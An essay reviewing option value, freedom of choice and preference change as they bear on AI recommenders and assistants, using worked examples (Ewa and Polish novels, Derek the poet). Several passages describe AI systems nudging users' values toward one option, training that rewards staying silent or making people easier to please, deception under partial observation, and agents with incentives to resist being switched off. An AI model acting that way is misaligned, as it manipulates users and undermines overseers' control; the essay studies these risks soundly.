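An option that someone would not choose today can still be valuable if their tastes may change. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between menus, sets of options from which they will later pick one. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. He also allowed two menus combined to be better than either alone, which makes sense for someone who does not yet know what they will want.

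With probabilities for the possible futures, one can calculate a menu's value as

value of menu = sum over futures of (probability × value of the best option in that future).

Suppose the woman's interest in her family's history is equally likely to revive or not. Thrillers (option A) will be worth 6 to her either way. Polish novels (option B) will be worth 10 if her interest revives, because she will love them, and 0 if it doesn't, because she will find them tedious.

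| What she can do | Value if her interest revives | Value if it does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose only A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Choose only B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, then choose A or B | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Without B she expects 6, so losing B lowers her expected value by 2. But if she had to choose today, she would pick A whether or not B was available, since 6 is more than 5. Today's feedback is therefore the same in both cases, and a system trained on it gets no higher score for keeping B.

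The loss depends on how likely she is to want B. If the chance were 10% instead of 50%, the loss would be only 0.4. The loss also depends on what else is available. If the shop sold Czech novels that she would enjoy just as much in the same future, losing the Polish ones would leave her no worse off.

People may not know how much flexibility is worth to them. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) use people's choices between menus and their later choices from those menus to identify when someone has completely overlooked a taste that later arises. If it never occurs to the woman that her interest might revive, she would pay nothing to keep B, although losing it still leaves her 2 worse off on average. A company that asked its users which options they wanted to keep would miss such losses.

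### Irreversibility and learning

Waiting is valuable only if people can learn something before they choose and cannot easily undo a mistake. Economists worked this out for decisions about nature, such as whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea, and Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate it in simpler notation. They define option value as the gain from being able to learn before deciding, provided that one has kept the choice open. For the woman's choice between A and B, this is

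option value = average of the best choice in each future − best average from choosing now = 8 − 6 = 2.

Option value is never negative, since someone who learns more can always ignore it and choose as they would have done anyway.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the idea with a wild perennial relative of maize found in the mountains of Mexico, which breeders might use to improve the crop. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefits at $3.1 billion for developing the land and $0.76 billion for preserving it. Preservation still has an option value of $0.33 billion, because research might show that the plant is worth far more than expected. Development should therefore go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

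Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Suppose the woman could restore B at a loss of 1 once she found that she wanted it. She would do so in only half of the futures, so she would lose 0.5 on average from the removal of B instead of 2. If restoring it meant losing more than 4, she would settle for A and bear the full loss. She therefore loses little if she can find a hidden book with one search, but she may lose a lot if she forgets a language.

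What she learns must also be reliable enough to act on. Suppose she has to choose based on a hunch about which future is coming. If her hunch is right 80% of the time, B is worth 8 to her when she has a hunch that B will be better, and she expects 7 overall. If it is right 60% of the time or less, she does no better than by always choosing A, so the option value is zero.

Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning does not depend on the first decision, which is reasonable when botanists can study a plant without anyone building on its habitat. But people often learn what they like by trying it. A feed that never shows B may take away both the option and the user's chance to find out whether they want it.

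There is little evidence on how large option values are, even for the environment, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for governments that uses environmental economists' name for the idea. It describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. These estimates are little guide to what a lost option in a feed or a chatbot would be worth.

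### Freedom of choice for its own sake

So far an option has counted only if someone might choose it. Sen points out that standard economic theory goes further and would count a consumer as exactly as well off if every option except the one they would choose disappeared. He thinks freedom may also matter for its own sake. Silva-Leander's working paper *Measuring Freedom* cites Sen's contrast between a starving man and a fasting man. Both go without food, but only the fasting man could eat. If someone emptied his kitchen, he would eat no less than before, but he would no longer be fasting by choice.

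Anyone who values freedom in this way needs some means of comparing menus. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three rules that look harmless:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one from both, does not change which menu offers more freedom.

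Together these rules imply that freedom must be measured by counting options. By the first rule, a menu with only a western offers as much freedom as one with only a musical. The two menus must still be equal after a comedy is added to each, and repeating such steps shows that all menus of the same size are equal. A western and a musical together offer more freedom than the western alone. Adding the comedy to both of those menus shows that three options offer more freedom than two, and the same reasoning extends to larger menus.

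Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. If freedom were measured by counting options, three dreadful films would offer more freedom than two excellent ones, and a shop could make up for dropping its Polish novels by adding as many extra editions of a thriller. In his 1987 lecture, he argued that measuring what people are able to do requires judging the value of the alternatives open to them.

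Foster traces the problem to the first rule. He shows that even with weaker versions of the other two rules, the only possible measures are counting options, counting them up to some limit, or treating all menus as equal. He also describes measures that use people's preferences. One values a menu by its best option. Another, which he credits to the economist Kenneth Arrow, assigns a probability to each preference a person might turn out to have and averages the value of the best option under each, as in the calculation for A and B.

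| Menu | Number of options | Best expected value if she chooses today | Expected value if she can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| A and nine near-copies of A | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Counting options ranks the last menu highest, even though its extra options offer nothing that A doesn't. Valuing the menu by today's best option gives B no value when A is also available. Averaging over possible preferences avoids both problems, but someone has to decide which preferences are possible and how likely each is. The average also leaves out any value that freedom has for its own sake, since it would give the fasting man's food no value if he were certain never to eat it.

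### Simulations of option loss

Mitelut and colleagues used simulations to show how an AI system that tries to give people what they value could still leave them with fewer options. They first simulated a person picking at random among four options. One always gives a reward of 1, and the others give 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time and 100 a hundredth of the time, so all four give 1 on average. An AI system that estimated the options' values from observed rewards still ranked some above others. Over ten runs, it ranked the option that gives 10 highest 31% of the time and the one that gives 100 highest only 18% of the time.

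The researchers then let the person's values drift at random, again with four options of equal average reward. Over 10,000 steps, the person kept choosing all four about equally often. They next added an AI system that recommended whichever option seemed most valuable. Each recommendation raised that option's value by only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person converged on a single option.

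Such small nudges can matter if they all go in the same direction, because they add up while random influences tend to cancel out. As a rough guide, 10,000 random pushes of equal size typically leave a net shift about 100 times the size of one push. 10,000 nudges in the same direction, each 1/200 the size of a random push, would add up to 50 times the size of one random push.

The other three options in this simulation were still available, but the person's values had moved away from them. The person also earned more total reward than without the AI system, because the nudges had raised the value of the favourite, so a company that measured satisfaction would have recorded an improvement.

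Mitelut and colleagues also tested a system whose model of the person's values was set at the start and never updated. This reduced the convergence but did not prevent it. Such a system can still keep recommending the same option, and each recommendation still makes that option more valuable.

The researchers built this reinforcement into the simulation, so the result shows that options can disappear this way, but not that they are likely to. Real people might ignore the recommendations or get bored with the favourite. Mitelut and colleagues call this type of result catastrophic for humanity's future, but a model with four options and an assumed influence is far too limited to support that claim.

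They propose that AI systems should protect people's options as a goal separate from doing what people ask. In another simulation, a hard limit on how far the system could shift the value of an option preserved the choices better, a result they call trivial. They also propose a formula that adds up the worth of all the goals a person could pursue, based on how good and how achievable each goal is. A plain total would let a large gain in one goal make up for the loss of another, so the formula applies a penalty factor to the worth of any goal that has declined.

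As printed, however, the formula adds no penalty when a goal disappears completely. With a penalty factor of 0.5, a goal that falls from 10 to 4 counts as 2 instead of 4, but a goal that falls from 10 to 0 counts as 0 with or without the penalty. Penalising the size of the fall, instead of scaling down what remains, would correct this.

Mitelut and colleagues also cite work in which helper agents learn to increase the number of situations another agent can reach. This is useful when the helper does not know what the other agent wants. But it has the same weakness as Pattanaik and Xu's measure, because it counts situations and so would rate opening ten routes to the same shop above opening one to a hospital.

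### The case for fewer options

Foster notes that a larger menu is better only if its benefits outweigh the extra effort of deciding, and this limits each of these arguments for keeping options. Suppose considering a book takes time and attention that the woman values at 0.1, and there is a 1% chance that she will want the book and value it at 4 more than A. The expected benefit of having it on her screen is only 0.04, so she is better off without it.

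Users have limited attention, so it makes sense for a recommender to show only five titles out of a million. But limited attention is a poor reason to delete the rest. If users can easily search the other titles, they keep most of the option value without having to look through them all.

Commitment is a stronger reason to give up an option. Silva-Leander opens with Homer's Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He tells the crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse does not hold for someone who expects to be tempted. For example, the woman who stays up watching clips might value a chapter of a novel at 6 and an hour of clips at 2, but know that she will watch the clips if they are available. A menu with only the novel is then worth 6 to her, and adding the clips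 lowers its value to 2.

Some things are also valuable only to people who stop looking for alternatives. A pupil who changes instruments every term will never play Bach well on any of them. In the example of A and B, waiting is worth 8. If committing to A today would raise its value from 6 to 9 in both futures, through practice or deeper knowledge, the woman should commit and give up B.

It matters who makes the commitment and how long it lasts. Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast, and they untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. A self-imposed block on late-night clips can work the same way if the user can lift it in the morning.

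## Whether feedback-trained systems can detect lost options

People who no longer miss an option seldom complain about losing it, so a system that learns only from their reactions may have no evidence of the loss. Other kinds of evidence can still reveal it. But a system that detects a loss may not report it, because training may reward silence.

### The argument from identical feedback

The case against detection has three premises:

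1. People react only to what a system has shown them, so their feedback is not about anything else.
2. Their standards may have adapted, so they may rate a narrow selection as highly as they once rated a wide one.
3. The harm may appear only after the optimisation horizon, or after the company has stopped collecting data.

Two situations can therefore differ in lost options and still produce the same feedback. Take Ania and Ewa, who both grew up speaking Polish and use the same online bookshop. It shows them only thrillers, and both give the thrillers four stars. A Polish novel would bore Ania. Ewa would love one, and her Polish is getting rusty. Write F for the feedback each of them gives and D for any calculation the shop might run on it. Since F(Ania) = F(Ewa),

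D(F(Ania)) = D(F(Ewa)).

A calculation that flags a loss for Ewa will also flag one for Ania. Neither a larger model nor a thousand more ratings of thrillers would help.

Researchers have proved related results about learning what people want. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even with infinite data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a data source as a function from reward functions to data, much like F. If two reward functions lead to the same data, no method that uses only those data can tell them apart.

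*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) has the result closest to lost options. It studies feedback from people who see only part of what an AI system did. Even if the system has exact information about what each person could see, their feedback may fit more than one reward function. This ambiguity disappears in one of the paper's examples but remains in another, where a system that chooses the wrong reward function performs badly by the person's true standards.

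### What the argument leaves open

The argument covers only cases where the feedback is identical. If Ewa searches for a Polish title and finds nothing, her record differs from Ania's. Small average differences can also be detectable. Suppose losing Polish novels lowers ratings by a tenth of a star on average, and ratings typically vary by about one star. Comparing 1,600 customers who have the novels with 1,600 who don't would usually reveal the difference.

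A system can also infer some things it can't observe. In an example from Dean and colleagues' review of models of how users and AI systems affect each other, watch time equals a video's quality multiplied by the viewer's attention span. A watch time of 6 could mean a quality of 2 and an attention span of 3, or the reverse, but a recommender that knows the quality can divide by it to find the attention span. Ewa's case is harder because her love of Polish novels doesn't affect how she rates thrillers.

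Identical feedback doesn't imply complete ignorance either. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a loss after the feedback = odds before it × (chance of this feedback with a loss ÷ chance of it without one).

When the two chances are equal, the feedback leaves the odds unchanged. If the shop knows from other sources that 30% of its Polish-speaking customers would enjoy Polish novels, its estimate stays at 30% for both women. That may well justify showing each of them a Polish novel. Human analysts with only the same records would be in the same position as the system, so the estimate depends on the other evidence available.

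### Exploration

The most direct way to get new evidence is random exploration, occasionally showing something other than the system's first choice. Suppose a shop has 10,000 books, shows each customer 50 a day and chooses 1% of those 50 at random. A particular novel will reach a particular customer by chance about once in 55 years. But across a million customers it will appear about 50 times a day, so the shop can soon learn whether people like Ewa tend to enjoy it. Exploration is therefore much better at finding losses shared by a group than losses peculiar to one person.

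Showing someone an option once may also give a misleading result. Ewa might skip the novel because her bus has arrived, or she might need three chapters to get used to reading Polish again. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a test of personal assistants from a million social media events, nearly 64% of which were skips. They counted skips as dislike only when a person repeatedly skipped similar posts, because a single skip might just mean the person was busy.

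Exploration usually lowers satisfaction somewhat at first. In a simulation in *PEARL* (2026), three-quarters of users changed their tastes over three rounds and then settled. By the tenth round, the system that had explored while tastes were changing was 3.6 points ahead of one that always picked the apparent favourite. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) used a language model to compare lists of five recommendations with and without exploration. The model chose the lists with exploration in 72.7% of cases for users with long histories, but chose those without it slightly more often for users with short histories. A language model's choices are only a rough guide to what users would prefer.

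### Groups kept off the system

A company can also keep a randomly chosen group off the system and compare it with everyone else. This can reveal a loss that no user has noticed, provided the company measures something other than ratings, such as whether people still read in Polish. A test that mostly measures whether people like the replies, as OpenAI's favourable A/B test of GPT-4o did, could miss such a loss.

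Such a comparison also has to last long enough. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a test on a Chinese streaming service with tens of millions of active users. The main measure was how many users returned the next day, because changes in the business and among competitors made long experiments "not feasible".

A change can pass a short test yet do permanent harm, as *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows with a model. In an invented example, 100 casual and 100 devoted users join a service each month. Half of the existing casual users and 90% of the devoted ones stay from month to month, which keeps their numbers steady at 200 and 1,000. An update then raises monthly retention to 70% for casual users and lowers it to 87% for devoted users. The next month, 1,010 existing users stay instead of 1,000, but the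 total number of users eventually falls from 1,200 to about 1,100.

| | Casual users | Devoted users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| After 1 month | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| After 5 months | 311 | 884 | 1,195 |
| Eventually | about 330 | about 770 | about 1,100 |

A one-month test would show growth, even though the service ends up about 8% smaller. Early results can also be too pessimistic. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports an experiment in which recommendations designed for long-term engagement raised podcast listening by 1.7% in the eighth week, and warns that early measurements might severely underestimate such effects.

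### Other people, earlier hopes and later regret

An easier method is to look at similar people who have more options. If many Polish speakers at another shop read Polish novels, some of Ewa's fellow customers probably would too. But people may have chosen the other shop because it stocks Polish books. Random assignment avoids this problem. For example, the randomized bedtime campaign on a short-video platform happened to reveal an unmet interest in celebrity clips.

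A person's past hopes are another clue. Ewa may have told a chatbot two years ago that she wanted to read to her grandchildren in Polish. If she now reads only thrillers, a system with that record has a reason to ask whether she still wants to. The mismatch doesn't prove a loss, because people change their minds. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated preferences related to a new experience they were planning, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences that took place, between two and five of the six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise, but a system clearly needs to check whether old statements still hold.

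Regret is more direct evidence of a loss, and it led some Claude users to give lower ratings after they had sent messages the chatbot drafted. But it comes late, and only to people who realise what they have lost. It may still help later users if the company learns from it.

Unlike a simple ratings model, today's chatbots have also learned from an enormous amount of text that languages fade without practice and that grandparents often want to pass theirs on. A chatbot could therefore warn Ewa without any feedback from her. This is the best reply to the argument from identical feedback, because general knowledge affects the odds that the system starts with. But that knowledge is about people like Ewa rather than Ewa herself, and some changes are hard for anyone to foresee. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul on experiences that transform a person's values, and say that such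 experiences are mostly inaccessible to AI assistants. If a man has no interest in children, he and his assistant may both be unable to predict what he would want after becoming a father.

### People's own sense of control

Mitelut and colleagues argue that people's sense of control is an unreliable guide to whether their options have shrunk. According to one theory they discuss, the brain predicts the result of an action and produces a sense of control when the prediction matches what happens. On this theory, someone who presses "next" and gets another video, as expected, would feel in control regardless of who chose the videos. Mitelut and colleagues also cite evidence that subliminal cues can create a false sense of control. They conclude that AI systems could reduce people's real power over their lives without reducing their sense of control. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential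 Decisions* (2026) raises a similar worry, that AI may preserve "the outward signs of choice" while weakening people's capacity to choose.

Much of the research that Mitelut and colleagues rely on concerns simple actions whose results appear within about a second. It shows that people's feeling of control can be wrong, but it doesn't show how well they judge their control over months or years. Some people do recognise that they are stuck, such as the students who used TikTok and would have paid for everyone to leave it.

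A feeling of lost control is stronger evidence that a user has lost something important than a feeling of control is that they haven't. Suppose 30% of users have had such a loss, and 80% of them feel in control, compared with 90% of other users. Learning that a user feels in control lowers the chance of a loss only from 30% to 28%, while learning that they don't raises it to 46%.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes a more informative test, asking whether users can explain why they got a recommendation and what the alternatives are. Ewa may feel entirely in control of her reading but still be unable to name a Polish novel the shop sells.

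### Variety of exposure

Researchers have also proposed measures of options that do not depend on satisfaction. The simplest use records of what people saw or chose. *MEMOIR* (2026) calculates two from users' activity, and both would work equally well on what a recommender displayed. One is

novelty rate = items the user has not met before ÷ all items in the period.

The other compares the mix of categories in neighbouring periods using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence, measured in bits, is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have no categories in common.

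Suppose the shop shows Ewa half Polish novels and half thrillers in March, then only thrillers from April on. The divergence from the previous month is 0.31 in April and 0 in May, because May's mix is the same as April's. An alarm based on it would sound once and then stop, although the Polish novels hadn't come back. The novelty rate could be 100% if every thriller was new to her. A direct measure of variety, such as the number of genres shown, would stay low, but it wouldn't show whether Ewa could have got anything else.

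### Reachability of items

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, measure what a user could get. They call an item reachable if some permitted change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The user might revise old ratings or react to new recommendations. The user's recourse is then

recourse = unseen items the user can reach ÷ all unseen items.

The calculation uses the recommender's scoring rule and does not depend on whether users are satisfied, so the argument from identical feedback does not apply to it.

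A recommender can make some items unreachable for every user. Suppose it uses matrix factorisation, which scores films using lists of numbers, and a romantic thriller's numbers are exactly halfway between those of a romance and a thriller. Its score will always be halfway between theirs. If the system recommends only the film with the highest score, it will never recommend the romantic thriller to anyone who has seen neither of the other two.

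Dean, Rich and Recht tested this on 10,681 films from the rating site MovieLens. When the model described each film with 16 numbers, about 60% of the films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or more numbers, about 99% were available. These are minimum figures because the test can overlook reachable films. The unavailable films tended to be unpopular, and they may stay that way if nobody sees them. More detailed models can also be harder to steer. When users could react to only five new films, the simpler models gave them more recourse. Users also had slightly more recourse when the five films were random than when they were the ones the system expected them to like best.

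Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extend the idea to recommenders with some randomness:

maximum reachability = the highest probability of getting the item, over everything the user is allowed to do.

Suppose a system recommends one of 1,001 items, choosing the top-ranked item 90% of the time and another at random otherwise. An item that the user can bring to the top has a maximum reachability of 90%, while any other item's is 0.01%. Randomness gives every item some chance of being recommended, but the user doesn't control that chance. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that more randomness also had a drawback, because it let other users affect a person's recommendations more.

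Curmei and colleagues prove that improving access to films need not make predictions less accurate. Adding one number to each film's description can leave every prediction unchanged while making every film reachable for users who control enough varied ratings. They also looked at whether users could overcome a bias towards popular films. In a recommender based on similarities between films, popularity correlated at 0.94 with a film's best possible availability, so the bias would persist whatever users did. In a recommender that used lists of numbers, the correlation was 0.57.

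A book may count as reachable even if no customer would ever think to give the ratings needed to reach it. For example, a Polish novel counts even if the only way to reach it is to give five cookery books one star each. The percentage of books that are reachable can also hide deletions. A shop where a customer can reach 600 of 1,000 books scores 60%, but if it deletes the other 400, it scores 100%.

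### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Work on the side effects of AI agents applies similar ideas to whole environments. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent by

average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0).

If an action makes three of ten previously reachable states permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.3. An agent that breaks a hundred vases therefore gets a larger penalty than one that breaks one. A cruder rule that checks only whether the agent can restore the baseline penalizes both equally.

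The choice of baseline can create odd incentives. In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent whose effects are measured against the starting state takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it, because eating it is irreversible. An agent whose effects are measured against a world in which it never acted rescues a vase for a reward, then puts it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the later consequences of each action with those of doing nothing at that moment. If a company used the starting state as the baseline for a user's options, its assistant would have a reason to obstruct her irreversible choices, such as selling her house.

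Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states:

penalty = sum over goals of |value attainable after acting − value attainable after doing nothing|.

Suppose an agent could achieve 10, 8 and 5 on three goals by doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 6 after some action. The method adds the sizes of the changes to get a penalty of 0 + 5 + 1 = 6, then scales the penalty and subtracts it from the agent's reward. It counts gains as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off. In simple grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects, because damage that hinders one goal usually hinders others.

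Both measures concern what the AI agent can still do. A recommender could promote Polish novels next year as easily as today, so it loses no options as Ewa forgets her Polish. *Be Considerate* (2021) criticises this focus on the agent's own abilities and adds other people's future welfare and agency to the reward.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much difference a person's actions can make. In information theory, it is the most that a person's choice of action could reveal about what happens next:

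empowerment = maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of the mutual information between actions and resulting states.

If each action reliably produces one result, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Eight buttons that each play a different song give 3 bits of empowerment, but they give none if they all play the same song.

An assistant can increase someone's empowerment without knowing what they want. *AvE* (2020), which tested the idea with real users, describes the assistant as clearing a path instead of carrying the person to a goal. Its method did no better than one that knew the goal. Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of parents who can holiday in far fewer places after having a child, and notes that nobody wants assistants to stop people having children.

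*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to coding assistants. The assistant completes only predictable text, as measured by a language model's probabilities, and leaves the important decisions to the programmer. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. Their running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant writes the first three pieces and stops. This division of labour is sensible, but a choice can be predictable because someone has forgotten the alternatives. If a programmer always uses the same library out of habit, the assistant may fill it in every time.

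*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that increasing one person's empowerment can reduce other people's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses this by combining people's power fairly across a population and over time. It also criticizes the classic measure of empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they can achieve their goals. Its own measure is based on a person's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want.

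The table applies three of these measures to ways in which Ewa might lose Polish novels.

| Loss | Variety of what she is shown | Reachability in the shop | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop deletes the novels | Falls if it used to show them | May rise, since deleted books do not count | Falls |
| The shop stops showing them | Falls | Falls if no ratings would bring them back | Falls if the model includes what she knows about |
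| Her Polish becomes too rusty | No direct change | No change | Falls if the model includes her skills |
| She can no longer come to want them | No direct change | No change | No change |

None of these measures directly detects the last kind of loss, because they all take what a person could come to want as given.

### Noticing changed preferences

Several recent benchmarks test whether AI models notice that a user's preferences have changed. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench from simulated users' histories, each with many conversations over six months. In one history, a woman who likes philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The model is given five replies and has to choose the one that suits her now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

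When they answered incorrectly, all 25 models in the main test favoured outdated preferences, which made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly, while ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores understate ordinary performance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five screening models, including some of the 25, all got wrong without the history.

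On a set of 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5%. Neither did better when given only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points respectively. They had trouble inferring the change, not just finding it in a long history. People can usually make the inference: in 87% of a sample of cases, most human annotators picked the intended new preference. *STALE* (2026) tests the similar skill of recognising when new information implicitly makes an old belief about the user false. In PersonaMem-v3, models and agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tracked preference changes correctly 57–80% of the time.

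These benchmarks measure how well a model tracks preferences, not whether it can detect lost options. A model with a perfect score on HorizonBench would always serve the user's latest preference, and the correct answer is never that the user has lost something. If Ewa has adapted to a shop without Polish novels, a model that is better at tracking preferences will recommend thrillers sooner and give her less reason to complain. People can also lose options without their preferences changing, as when a shop hides books that someone still wants.

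A benchmark for detecting lost options could use pairs of users like Ania and Ewa, who give identical ratings but differ in one clue, such as Ewa's old remark about her grandchildren. It would reward models for raising the matter with Ewa but not with Ania.

### Reporting and acting on a loss

Even if a model can detect what Ewa has lost, training may not reward it for telling her. Suppose reminders about her Polish get a thumbs-up 3% of the time and suggestions of another thriller get one 5% of the time. Training on thumbs-up would make the reminders rarer, even if the model still had the knowledge needed to give them. A company could reward reminders separately, but it would need some way to check them other than users' approval, or the model might learn to give only the warnings users like.

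Models sometimes leave out alternatives they can describe. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With neutral information in memory, assistants picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. When the memory contained a preference for short answers, the rate rose to 38% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek but stayed at 3% for Luna. The increase came from the stored preference rather than feedback training, but training that rewards brevity could plausibly have the same effect.

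Assistants are also poor at giving warnings that nobody asked for. In one PersonaMem-v3 task, they had to notice that a user was about to make a mistake, such as planning to catch a train to Newark when their flight left from JFK airport in New York. They succeeded only 8–13% of the time. More frequent warnings wouldn't necessarily help, because people may soon ignore an assistant that keeps interrupting them needlessly. When there was nothing worth mentioning, the set-ups that used GPT-5.5 stayed silent less than half the time, compared with 79–89% for the Gemini and Claude set-ups.

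Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users, as people do in their relationships. An assistant could ask Ewa whether she still hopes to read to her grandchildren in Polish, and leave the decision to her. If it filled her recommendations with Polish novels without asking, it would be acting on a guess, and the same guess would be wrong for Ania.

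## Which preferences a system should serve when preferences change

Even a system that notices every change in a person's preferences needs a rule for which preferences to act on. Serving the latest preferences can reward a system for making people easier to please, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Serving the earliest can lock in wishes that people would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt the example of Derek, a reluctant poet, from Parfit. His case is hard even though nobody is trying to manipulate him.

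Derek longs to be a poet, even at the cost of his happiness, but he hates the life once his AI assistant has motivated him to take it up. An assistant that serves his original preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, while one that serves his later preference will help him stop.

Derek's preferences as a poet may deserve more weight because he has tried the life. But he allowed for unhappiness when he formed the ambition, and many people admire artists who put their work before their comfort. Carroll, Foote and colleagues judge the push into poetry undesirable, though they concede that readers may disagree with their verdicts.

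### Choosing for changing selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considers a man who, when he was young, most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want this later. He no longer wants it. Parfit asks whether the early wish still gives him a reason to write poems. Few people think it does, which is a problem for any theory that gives equal weight to a person's desires at all times. Parfit takes more seriously the view that reasons depend on what a person wants or values now. That view gives a person an answer at every moment, but the answers can conflict as the person changes, and an assistant that plans over decades needs a single plan.

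Another of Parfit's characters, a young Russian nobleman, foresees the conflict. He signs a document that will give away the land he inherits, arranges that only his wife can revoke it, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. When he asks in middle age, she has to decide whether to follow his earlier or his current wishes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe an AI assistant in a similar position. Alice tells it to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and help her order a burger.

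In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist discusses choices that shape the chooser's preferences. For example, you might wish you were single if you married, and wish you were married if you stayed single. Bykvist proposes judging each life by how you would feel about it while leading it, not from outside. On this view, the ambitious Derek's longing for poetry has no bearing on how good a poet's life would be for him. But this test favours any life that the person leading it has come to like. Bob is delighted with his life as a conspiracy theorist, so the test counts in favour of turning him into one.

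L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as having a child, change people in ways they cannot imagine beforehand. Because they can't choose by picturing the results, Paul suggests they ask whether they want to discover who they would become. An assistant could tell Derek how other aspiring poets had fared, but on Paul's view a person who chose by statistics alone would give up something important about choosing for themselves. Her proposal is more useful to a person facing one large decision than to an assistant, because an assistant cannot want the discovery on Derek's behalf and because curiosity about one's future self could equally justify becoming a parent or a conspiracy theorist.

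Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like a group that has to decide together. Each self scores the options, and the person takes a weighted average. With only two Dereks, this is

value = w × (ambitious Derek's score) + (1 − w) × (poet Derek's score).

Suppose the ambitious Derek scores a life in poetry at +10, the poet scores it at −10, and both score an ordinary life at 0. Poetry wins if w, the weight on the ambitious Derek's score, is above one half and loses if it is below. The result therefore depends on the weight, which the scores don't determine. Averaging also requires a point to mean the same for both Dereks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that dividing people into momentary selves ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

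### Four objectives compared

Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine eight training objectives. Four of them score behaviour by a person's real-time, final, initial or next-step preferences, and these resemble current practice. The other four are attempts to do better, and the table gives the best policy under each of them in the paper's main examples. Diana is the tired woman on the couch whose AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, and the reader is someone who is attracted to clickbait at first and later becomes disillusioned with it.

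| Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | The reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person as they would have been without the system | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Show clickbait | Leave alone |
| The person at each moment, with all influence banned | Leave alone | Leave alone | Show news | Leave alone |
| One privileged self: the original | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Show clickbait | Leave alone |
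| One privileged self: the changed one | Show conspiracy theories | Leave alone | Show news | Nudge |
| Every possible self, with a veto for each | Leave alone | Leave alone | Show news | Leave alone |

Many people would want an assistant that leaves Bob alone and nudges Diana. No row gives both results, and no other formula using only these numbers could, because the numbers are identical in the two cases. To treat Bob and Diana differently, somebody has to add a judgement about conspiracy theories and exercise.

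### Preferences the person would have had anyway

The natural-shift objective scores each step by the preferences that the person would probably have had at that time without the system. In the notation of the DR-MDP, step t earns

sum over θ of P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(step t).

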